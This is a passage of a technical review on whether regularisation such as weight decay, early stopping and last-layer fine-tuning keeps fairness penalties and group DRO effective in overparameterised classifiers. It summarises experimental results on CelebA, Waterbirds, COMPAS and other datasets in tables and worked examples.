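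At width 64, MinDiff alone raised the error, while adding early stopping or flooding lowered it to about one point below that of ordinary training. Those two results are too close to rank. The better strength of weight decay depended on the width. A value of 0.001 helped at width 64 but did nothing at width 19. A value of 0.1 helped at width 19, but at width 64 it gave a higher error than MinDiff alone. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked well, but flooding helped only a little. A developer would therefore have to tune the regulariser for each network and dataset.

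The table has no row for a regulariser without MinDiff, so early stopping or flooding might have lowered the error without the penalty. The early-stopping runs partly settle this, because the researchers repeated them at three strengths of MinDiff. At width 64, as λ rose from 0.5 to 1 and then 1.5, the error fell from 5.45% to 4.79% and 4.70% with early stopping, but rose from 5.88% to 6.06% and 6.07% without it. A stronger penalty therefore helped only when training stopped early, which is good evidence that early stopping kept the penalty working.

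Those runs used the ordinary validation loss to decide when to stop. Using the total loss, which includes MinDiff, gave an error of 6.80% at λ = 1.5, worse than not stopping early. Smaller training batches, another mild regulariser, helped only near the interpolation threshold, because networks then had to be wider to fit all the training data.

### Fine-tuning only the last layer

One can also keep training error above zero by training only a few of the weights. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, added a fairness penalty to last-layer retraining, starting from a ResNet-18 that they had trained on CelebA in the ordinary way. For the full method they used a balanced set of 1,569 images from each combination of gender and hair colour. The table gives the equalised-odds gap, taken as the larger of the gaps in true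 and false positive rates:

| Method | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, penalty | 0.0 points | 49.9 points | 91.4% |
| Last layer, no penalty | 30.8 points | 32.7 points | 91.3% |
| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 points | 20.7 points | 90.8% |
| Last layer, penalty | 17.7 points | 15.3 points | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 3.1 points | 10.7 points | 89.2% |

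In the first row, the penalty vanished again: fairness was perfect in training, but the gap was 50 points on new images. The last layer has only about a thousand weights, too few to fit all 6,276 balanced images, so the penalty stayed active. The network also seems to have learned useful features already, as Menon and colleagues found with other large networks. Mao and colleagues retrained the last layer on 428 pictures of hair cut out and placed on a grey background. On similar pictures, the retrained network's accuracy for the worst group was 86.3%, compared with 26.8% for the original network on full photographs. Cutting away the face also removes much of the shortcut, which may explain some of the improvement.

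The small number of weights can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on the balanced data, and every choice except the input layer avoided the overfitting, even though some of those blocks have millions of weights. On UTKFace, where the task was to classify people as over 35 or not, the test gap was 14.1 points with a penalty on the whole network and 14.0 with a penalty on the last layer alone. It fell to 2.6 only when they combined the penalty with balanced data, which lowered accuracy by about two points.

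Balanced data may help partly by correcting the penalty. The formula that both Cherepanova and colleagues and Mao and colleagues give for the equalised-odds penalty divides a group's missed positives by the size of the whole group instead of by its number of positives. Suppose a network misses half of the blond men and half of the blond women in the CelebA training set. The true gap in miss rates is zero, but the formula gives 1.0% for men and 12.1% for women, a difference of 11 points. This distortion disappears when every group is half positive.

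Other researchers have tried to fix the training objective. *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) aims to make fairness constraints hold on new data when classes are imbalanced, though Mao and colleagues object that the method needs much more computation than standard training. *Thumb on the Scale* finds that weighting the losses still works when retraining only the last layer, provided the weights account for how overparameterised the model is.

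*Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, presented in 2026, recommends deliberate overcompensation. The developer requires a gap on the training data that slightly favours the group the model would otherwise disadvantage, rather than a gap of zero. One reason this could work is that a network with zero loss on every example has no gap in either direction, so it cannot meet the requirement by memorising. The paper also derives a range in which to search for the right amount of overcompensation. By its criterion, the correction succeeds when training examples from each group contribute equally, on average, to the model's predictions. The theory concerns the limit of very large models and datasets, but its predictions also closely matched the behaviour of moderately large models.

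### When parity in training does not carry over

A demographic-parity penalty can stay active at zero training error, but the parity it achieves in training may still fail on new people. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measure this failure as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data, where the gap is the difference in average prediction between two groups. For fixed group sizes n₀ and n₁ that add up to n, one of their bounds is

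fairness generalisation error ≤ (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)) · √(nI/2)

Here I is the mutual information between the trained weights and the training inputs, including group membership. It measures how much one could learn about the people in the training set from the weights. With 2,500 people, the bound is 0.056√I for two equal groups and 0.156√I for groups of 250 and 2,250. The true labels do not appear in this bound, but the corresponding bound for equalised odds depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label, which in CelebA is blond men.

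The weights of a large network can carry so much information that the bound excludes no possible value. A tighter version uses only the model's fairness losses. It assumes that a coin toss decides which example in each pair goes into the training set, and measures how much the differences in loss reveal about the tosses, much as a membership inference attack does.

Laakom and colleagues tested neural networks on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, using 1,050 training runs for each data point. On COMPAS, demographic-parity gaps were larger on test data than on training data, both with ordinary training and with each of the three penalties they compared, especially when there were few training examples. Some penalties slightly reduced this difference between the test and training gaps, while others doubled it in certain cases. The tighter bounds on the difference were close to the measured values.

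Because the bounds are smallest for equal groups, they also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. The table gives the test gap between men and women on COMPAS, in percentage points. DiffDP penalises the difference in average predictions, and HSIC and Prejudice Remover penalise statistical dependence on the group:

| Penalty | 250 examples, usual batches | 250 examples, balanced batches | 2,500 examples, usual batches | 2,500 examples, balanced batches |
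|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Balanced batches narrowed the gap in every case, by a factor of about ten in the best ones, but probably not mainly by reducing overfitting. Overfitting should shrink as data grow, yet with the usual batches the HSIC gap stayed close to 10 points at every sample size. Balancing also helped most at 2,500 examples, where there should have been the least overfitting to remove. A likelier explanation is that the penalty works better during training when each batch contains enough people from both groups to estimate the gap.

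## Does strong weight decay help when training puts extra weight on the worst-off group?

Instead of penalising a gap between groups, a developer can make training concentrate on whichever group is doing worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by minimising the highest average loss among the groups:

min_w max_g L_g(w)

Here L_g(w) is the average training loss on group g. The method needs group labels for training examples but not for test examples. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked far better on image datasets with strong regularisation, but the same regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training.

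### How group DRO adjusts the weights

Group DRO keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights always add up to 1. Each step raises the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the network:

q_g ← q_g exp(η_q L_g(w)) / Σ_h q_h exp(η_q L_h(w))

w ← w − η Σ_g q_g ∇L_g(w)

The step size η_q controls how quickly the group weights change. Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 each, one has a loss of 2, the others have losses of 0.1, and η_q is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, ten steps would raise the first group's weight to 0.69. In practice, that group's loss falls as training puts more weight on it, and the weight then shifts to another group. Sagawa and colleagues preferred these gradual changes to an earlier, sometimes unstable algorithm that picked out the worst group at every step.

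Reweighting by group size fixes the weights in advance, so they do not change if a small group turns out to be easy to classify or a large group turns out to be hard. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights would give the same solution as group DRO, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

Like MinDiff, group DRO has nothing left to correct once a network has zero loss on every training example, even if the network classifies new members of the worst group badly.

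### Strong regularisation with and without group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. The standard L2 penalty for ResNet50 was 0.0001. The strong penalty was 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping meant one pass through the images instead of 300 for Waterbirds or 50 for CelebA, and three passes instead of 20 for MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

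| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
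| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With group DRO, the strong penalty more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA and added 7.7 points on Waterbirds, while average test accuracy fell by about one point on each. On MultiNLI, BERT had no L2 penalty by default, and adding one with a strength from 0.01 to 10 gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy, so the MultiNLI rows include no strong penalty. Early stopping helped on all three datasets.

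Under ordinary training, the strong penalty cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, and early stopping cut it to 6.7%. A network that can no longer fit every example has to make some mistakes, and mistakes on the 56 waterbirds on land barely raise the average loss. Group DRO prevents this by putting extra weight on the worst-off group, so mistakes there raise the training loss much more.

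These results are direct evidence against the idea that less overfitting makes a classifier fairer. On Waterbirds with ordinary training, strong weight decay shrank the gap between worst-group training and test accuracy from 40.0 points to 14.4. But worst-group test accuracy fell, because the network now misclassified 64.3% of that group's training images. With group DRO, strong weight decay shrank the gap from 23.1 points to 12.9 and raised worst-group training error to only 2.5%, so worst-group test accuracy improved.

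The harm on CelebA was much smaller. Accuracy on blond men fell from 41.1% to 37.8%, so the network misclassified six more of the 180 blond men in the test set. But average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, so a developer tuning the penalty by average accuracy would have preferred the network that did slightly worse on blond men.

The strong-penalty runs also used a lower learning rate, 100 times smaller on Waterbirds and ten times smaller on CelebA, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the L2 penalty. The penalty rose 10,000-fold on Waterbirds and 1,000-fold on CelebA, but the shrinkage at each step, ηλ, rose only 100-fold on both. The lower learning rate may also have helped to stop the networks from fitting every example. The early-stopping runs avoid this problem because they differed from the standard runs only in the length of training.

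The strong penalty also left some overfitting. With group DRO on Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

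In a wider search over penalties and stopping times, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than reweighting by group size on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%). On the two image datasets, group DRO had one extra setting to tune, the size adjustment C. Ordinary training reached only 63.7% and 47.8% on those datasets, so most of the improvement over it came from giving small groups more weight, which both methods do.

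### Why the weights stop mattering

When the training data are linearly separable, an unpenalised linear classifier trained with the logistic (or cross-entropy) loss approaches the same maximum-margin separator regardless of how the examples are weighted. During training, the classifier's parameters grow without limit and only their direction converges.

A case with two training examples shows how the weighting fades. One example, at x = 1, is positive and counts 20 times. The other, at x = −1, is negative and counts once. The classifier's score is ax + b, and the penalty is (λ/2)a². Minimising the weighted sum of the losses plus the penalty gives:

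| Penalty λ | Slope a | Decision boundary | Average training loss (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 | x = −0.89 | 0.31 |
| 0.012 | 5 | x = −0.30 | 0.016 |
| 0.00004 | 10 | x = −0.15 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches x = 0 | approaches 0 |

With equal weights, the boundary would be at 0 whatever the penalty. Counting the positive example 20 times pushes the boundary away from it. For large scores, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), where m is the score in favour of the true label, so multiplying the loss by 20 has the same effect as lowering m by ln 20, or about 3. The best b is half of that, about 1.5, which puts the boundary at −1.5/a. As a grows, the boundary moves back towards the midpoint. A penalty keeps a finite, so the solution depends on the weights.

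Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the training data, they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82% uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation.

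An L2 penalty of 0.001 restored some of the effect of the class weights, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton suggest that dropout failed because it does not prevent large model parameters. They also point out that, awkwardly for developers, the influence of a class weight now depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern, but only when the training data were balanced.

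The loss weights can take a very long time to lose their influence. BERT usually needs three or four passes of fine-tuning, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments its predictions took over 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights. Early stopping can therefore preserve the effect of weighting without any regularisation penalty. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses this early phase mathematically for overparameterised models, but only for squared loss.

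### How strong the penalty must be

Group DRO changes its group weights during training, so results about fixed weights do not automatically apply to it. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extend those results to any method that reweights examples during training. For overparameterised linear classifiers, they prove that if the example weights converge to positive values, the method converges to the same maximum-margin separator as ordinary training. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks trained on regression with squared loss.

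They then show that an L2 penalty makes reweighting or group DRO give a different result from ordinary training only if it is large enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. In regression, if the penalised network's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ordinary training by at most a constant times √ε. They illustrate this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits. With a penalty of 0.1, ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss and the same weights. With a penalty of 10, the loss stayed above zero and the three solutions differed.

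No single penalty strength works everywhere. In the 2019 experiments with group DRO, the strong penalty lowered average training accuracy from 100.0% to 95.0% on CelebA but only to 99.1% on Waterbirds. A worse training fit also does not guarantee better worst-group accuracy, as the results for ordinary training show.

The theorem for classification is less restrictive than the one for regression. It says that a wide network with a training loss below ε agrees with the maximum-margin classifier on every new example that this classifier scores beyond

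C / √(ln(1/(2ε)))

in either direction, for some constant C. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces this threshold only from 0.51C to 0.28C. The weights can therefore still affect examples near the boundary when the training loss is tiny. This may help to explain why group DRO beat ordinary training by 16.9 points on Waterbirds under standard regularisation, even though both networks fitted every training image. Zhai and colleagues also assume very long training and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, and a fine-tuned ResNet50 may meet neither condition.

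### Balancing the data instead

Training on a subset with equal-sized groups can move the maximum-margin boundary without any regularisation penalty. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared this method with group DRO and with reweighting, in which they drew examples from every group equally often, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They also used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where the task is to detect toxicity and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or race.

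For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with weight decay from 0.0001 to 1, and chose the settings and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last column shows how far the average fell when they allowed only a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Fall with weak regularisation |
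|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12.0 points |
| Balanced subset | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

Training on the balanced subset worked about as well as group DRO except on MultiNLI, hardly needed regularisation, and took about an eighth of the time per pass. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO did better on MultiNLI because few sentence pairs contain the negation words that serve as the shortcut, so discarding most of the data does more harm than good.

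Reweighting and group DRO needed regularisation, but it did not have to be weight decay. The best group DRO run on CelebA used a decay of 0.0001, the weakest available, and stopped after about 15 of 60 passes. Its worst-group accuracy of 86.9% is close to the 86.7% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with a penalty 1,000 times stronger. The five best runs had accuracies within a point of one another despite using very different decay strengths. On Waterbirds, the best run combined the strongest decay, 1.0, with stopping after six passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

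Early stopping also makes reweighting more like subsampling. Training for the best reweighted model on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. If each pass draws 4,795 images, a quarter of them from each group, the model had trained on about 64% of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land, and on each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 64 times. Longer training would include more of the majority group but repeat the same 56 images thousands of times.

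Strong weight decay does not always leave the worst group with very low accuracy under ordinary training, which complicates the 2019 finding. Idrissi and colleagues' best ordinary run on CelebA used a decay of 0.1 and reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' network with the same nominal penalty reached 37.8%. Idrissi and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy. The stopping rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Sagawa and colleagues also used it in their wider search and reached only 47.8%.

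### Newer work on pretrained models

Studies from 2024 onwards do not show that strong weight decay is generally necessary when fine-tuning with balanced data. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* provides a demanding test because it fine-tuned pretrained networks almost to zero loss, without early stopping. It used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.00001, which together shrink the weights by at most one part in a billion per step, so there was effectively no weight decay.

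They balanced the classes rather than the groups. When they repeated or upweighted examples of the rarer class, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting of the minority group within the rarer class, and note that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent it. Removing examples of the more common class worked much better on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy reached 74.1%.

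On Waterbirds, however, removing data lowered worst-group accuracy. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Discarding part of the larger class, then repeating examples of the smaller one until the classes were the same size, worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with worst-group accuracies of 81.1% and 77.6%. With suitable balancing, larger pretrained models also tended to do better on the worst group, in some cases well after they had fitted every training example.

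*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuning pretrained models on a small balanced dataset made them significantly more robust than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one. When developers retrain only the last layer, the choice of group weights can also make the strength of the regularisation penalty matter less. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) chose group weights that allowed for the small size of some groups, instead of simply equalising the groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy then varied less with the strength of an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the model's parameters.

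Group DRO still needs something to limit overfitting, and researchers often use early stopping. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that about five passes through the data were generally enough for near-optimal results after last-layer retraining, and that longer group DRO training lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls the early-stopped version the most competitive form of group DRO. Even with early stopping, group DRO can still react too strongly to noisy losses at the start of training, so *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives all groups equal weight for the first few passes.

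*STaR-DRO* (2026), which adapts group DRO to structured prediction, recommends substantial weight decay, roughly 0.05 to 0.15, and often stronger decay when there are many groups or very small ones. It treats decay as part of what makes the reweighting work, which fits the theory. However, the effect can depend heavily on the learning rate. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but reduced it from 58.3% to 49.3% at 0.001. At the higher rate, the same increase in decay raised worst-group accuracy from 51.1% to 60.5% for invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every environment.

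Even a well-regularised group DRO model should be compared with a carefully tuned ordinary classifier. In the 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues, which includes group DRO, most fairness methods did not clearly beat such a classifier.

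## Does tuning weight decay alone make an ordinary classifier fairer?

Weight decay is one of the settings developers tune when they train an ordinary classifier many times and keep the version that does best on validation data. If raising it reliably narrowed the group gap, developers could make a classifier fairer with no fairness penalty and no group labels in the training data. They would need group labels only to check the result. Experiments in 2020 and 2021 on tabular data offer some support for this, but a large 2026 benchmark on images offers very little.

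### Tuning on tabular data

The case for tuning starts with *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2020), which tuned a linear classifier, a random forest, a small neural network and XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The task in German Credit is to separate good credit risks from bad ones. The groups compared were men and women, except in COMPAS, where they were white people and everyone else.

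Their search method, FairBO, uses the results of earlier runs to predict how a new combination of settings x would perform. It then tries the combination with the highest value of

EI(x) · P(c(x) ≤ ε)

EI(x) is the expected improvement in accuracy over the best sufficiently fair classifier so far, c(x) is the group gap, and ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. With a limit of 10 points on the demographic-parity gap, the best linear classifiers FairBO found had validation errors of 17.5% on Adult, 19.6% on German Credit and 30.7% on COMPAS. A method that built the constraint into training did slightly better, at 16.4%, 18.5% and 28.5%, but two other such methods did worse than FairBO on every dataset. These errors were measured on the same validation data used to guide the search, so they may be a little too low.

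Perrone and colleagues then looked at which settings mattered most. For each model and dataset, they trained 1,000 randomly chosen configurations and used a method called fANOVA to estimate how much of the variation in the demographic-parity gap was due to each setting.

| Model | Most important setting | Range searched |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Regularisation strength | 0.001 to 1,000 |
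| Random forest | Maximum tree depth | 1 to 5 |
| XGBoost | L1 penalty, or number of trees | 0.001 to 1,000, or 1 to 256 |
| Neural network | Initial learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.01 |

Most of these settings control how closely a model can fit its training data. The results for equal opportunity were similar. With the most important setting fixed, fewer of the random configurations on Adult were fair.

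The evidence for weight decay itself is weaker. The neural network search included an L2 penalty of up to 0.1, but the learning rate mattered more. Importance scores also measure only how much the gap varies with a setting, so a setting could score highly because some of its values make the gap much worse.

### Why a penalty can narrow the demographic-parity gap

Perrone and colleagues offer a short argument for why more regularisation should mean a smaller gap. Take a linear classifier that predicts "positive" when w·x ≥ 0. Let S be the sensitive feature, coded 0 or 1, and let w_s be its weight, which we can take to be positive. If S is unrelated to the other features, then

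demographic-parity gap ≤ P(−w_s ≤ w·x < 0 | S = 0)

This holds because changing only S from 0 to 1 raises a person's score by w_s, so the prediction changes only if the original score was below zero by no more than w_s. The right-hand side is the share of group 0 with scores in that range, which narrows as w_s shrinks.

They conjecture that regularisation works by preventing overfitting, which leaves the model less able to distinguish the groups. Neither the importance analysis nor the bound tests this. A classifier could put a large weight on sex because sex helps to predict income in the data, and more data would not remove that weight. A penalty that shrank it would discard a real pattern rather than an accidental one.

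The bound also depends on w_s relative to the rest of the score. If a penalty halves every weight, the band becomes half as wide, but everyone's score also halves, so no prediction changes. The penalty has to shrink w_s more than the other weights. This can happen in ridge regression, which shrinks the weights on low-variance features most. A yes-or-no feature that splits the population in half has a variance of 0.25. With λ = 0.25, its weight halves, while a feature with variance 1 keeps 80% of its weight. The difference disappears if the developer first rescales every feature to variance 1.

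A penalty can also close the gap in a much less useful way. Most classifiers add a constant to the score, the intercept, which penalties usually leave alone. Suppose the intercept is −1, the sensitive feature has a weight of 1, and the other features contribute a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in both groups. Shrinking all the weights but not the intercept gives:

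| Size of weights | Positive predictions, S = 0 | Positive predictions, S = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.9% | 50.0% | 19.1 points |
| One half | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points |
| One quarter | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| One tenth | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

The gap closes because the classifier no longer gives anyone a positive prediction. An infinitely strong penalty always makes the classifier ignore its input and give everyone the same answer, which satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds on any dataset. Accuracy can still differ between groups. In Adult, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn over $50,000, so answering "no" for everyone is right for about 70% of the men and 89% of the women.

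Some models in the experiments seem to have achieved parity by giving everyone, or nearly everyone, the same answer. In one run on Adult, a random search found random forests with a demographic-parity gap below 5 points only at an accuracy of about 76.3%, which is what answering "no" for everyone achieves. Adversarial debiasing, one of the specialised fairness methods, had an error of 23.7% on Adult, the same as answering "no" for everyone. FairBO's linear classifier was clearly better, with an error of 17.5%.

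But the importance scores cover every configuration, including the useless ones. A linear classifier with a penalty of 1,000 has weights at or near zero, so a search that includes such large penalties is bound to show that the penalty affects demographic parity. The neural network's learning rate may matter for a similar reason. At a rate of 0.000001 and a fixed number of passes through the data, the network's weights hardly change from their random starting values.

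### Fairness for free

In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) looked for classifiers that were fairer than an ordinary one and at least as accurate. On each of four datasets, they trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They then trained 960 networks with each of two fairness methods and kept the fairest one that matched the ordinary network's validation accuracy.

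The more successful method was adversarial. A second network guesses people's protected attributes from the classifier's predictions, and training penalises the classifier when the guesses are accurate. The table gives test results for this method. In Bank, the classifier predicts which customers will open a term deposit, and in HHP it predicts patients' risk of death.

| Dataset and groups | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Demographic-parity gap, ordinary | Demographic-parity gap, adversarial |
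|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68.8% | 69.4% | 14.5 points | 2.6 points |
| COMPAS, gender | 68.8% | 69.4% | 23.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Adult, gender | 85.4% | 85.6% | 18.4 points | 14.9 points |
| Bank, age | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| HHP, age | 86.0% | 86.4% | 39.7 points | 38.9 points |

The gap narrowed substantially on COMPAS, somewhat on Adult and hardly at all on the other two datasets. The ordinary networks also overfitted most on COMPAS, so Islam and colleagues examined it more closely. They turned off dropout and the L2 penalty and varied the number of hidden layers. As the networks grew, the ordinary ones fitted the training data better than the fair ones did. But the ordinary networks were less accurate on test data at every size, because the fairness term had regularised the fair ones.

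That result shows that a fairness term can reduce overfitting. A developer tuning weight decay needs to know whether reducing overfitting makes a classifier fairer, which the result doesn't show. The fair networks also had better demographic parity on the training data, so better generalisation can't account for the whole improvement. The search barely tested weight decay, since the only L2 penalties it included were 0 and 0.00001.

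They do show that ordinary settings matter in combination with a fairness method. When they kept the best ordinary network's settings and tuned only the strength of the fairness term, no network on Adult or Bank met their standard, and only one on COMPAS met it for most measures. The search varied network size, batch size, learning rate, dropout and several other settings together, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

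Another explanation is that the developer selects a fairer network, which need not overfit any less. Two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes but on different people, so a developer who trains 960 networks can pick one whose mistakes are spread more evenly across groups. Islam and colleagues mention this possibility themselves and call it "gerrymandering" the errors.

### Weight decay in a benchmark of seven image datasets

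The most direct test of weight decay comes from Tan and colleagues' NH-Fair benchmark. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 with ordinary training, allowing 100 to 200 trials of different settings on each dataset. The weight decay could be 0 or one of four strengths from 0.00001 to 0.01. For each dataset, they plotted every candidate by its accuracy on the two groups and kept the one closest to the point representing the best accuracy any candidate reached on each group. They then compared tuned L2 decay with an L1 penalty and with no decay.

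The table gives the accuracy gap between two groups, except for the two skin-disease datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, where it gives the AUC gap. The equalised-odds gap is the average difference in accuracy between groups within each true class. The spread is the standard deviation of the accuracy gap across runs with L2 decay. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset and groups | Accuracy gap, no decay | Accuracy gap, L2 | Change | Spread | Change in equalised-odds gap |
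|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 6.91 | 6.76 | −0.15 | 0.34 | +0.24 |
| UTKFace, race | 2.92 | 2.26 | −0.66 | 0.64 | −0.40 |
| FairFace, gender | 0.63 | 0.87 | +0.24 | 0.51 | −0.23 |
| Facet, gender | 4.39 | 4.31 | −0.08 | 1.13 | −0.21 |
| HAM10000, age | 3.42 | 4.11 | +0.69 | 2.08 | −0.03 |
| Fitz17k, skin type | 2.94 | 2.92 | −0.02 | 1.14 | +0.16 |
| Waterbirds, background | 4.00 | 2.87 | −1.13 | 0.85 | +2.57 |

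L2 decay narrowed the accuracy gap on five datasets and widened it on two, and on average the gap shrank by 0.16 points. Only the changes on UTKFace and Waterbirds were larger than the spread between L2 runs. The runs without decay varied even more on these two datasets, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.01 respectively. With five runs per setting, both changes are only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. Accuracy on the worse-off group rose on four datasets and fell on three, and the largest change was a rise of 0.8 points on Waterbirds.

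These results make a large benefit unlikely under these training conditions, but they can't rule out a small one. Tan and colleagues conclude that developers who care about fairness can spend less of their tuning budget on weight decay.

Waterbirds is the odd case, because L2 decay narrowed the accuracy gap there but widened the equalised-odds gap from 30.9 to 33.5 points. That increase is about 1.7 standard errors, which is not very surprising as the most extreme of this many comparisons. But the two measures can easily disagree on this dataset. The groups are the two backgrounds, and each has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds in the test set. Suppose a classifier has these accuracies:

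| | Landbirds | Waterbirds | All birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land background | 99% | 40% | 85.9% |
| Water background | 85% | 90% | 86.1% |
| Gap | 14 points | 50 points | 0.2 points |

The classifier relies heavily on the background, and the 32-point equalised-odds gap reflects this. The accuracy gap is close to zero because the errors on waterbirds over land roughly offset those on landbirds over water.

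### Optimisers, model size and augmentation

Tan and colleagues also compared four optimisers (SGD, Adam, AdamW and Adagrad) and four sizes of ResNet, with 18 to 101 layers. They also tried RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and shifts to the training images. Ordinary training used only horizontal flips. The first three columns of figures give the difference between the largest and smallest accuracy gap for each choice, and the last two give the effect of RandAugment. The figures for the two skin-disease datasets again use AUC instead of accuracy.

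| Dataset | L2 or no decay | Four optimisers | Four model sizes | RandAugment, change in gap | RandAugment, change for worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.15 | 1.13 | 0.47 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| UTKFace | 0.66 | 1.33 | 0.23 | +0.08 | +0.41 |
| FairFace | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.32 | +0.57 | +1.35 |
| Facet | 0.08 | 2.57 | 1.33 | −0.53 | +0.69 |
| HAM10000 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 1.38 | +0.88 | 0.00 |
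| Fitz17k | 0.02 | 1.40 | 1.28 | −0.41 | +1.76 |
| Waterbirds | 1.13 | 2.22 | 0.98 | +0.27 | +0.32 |

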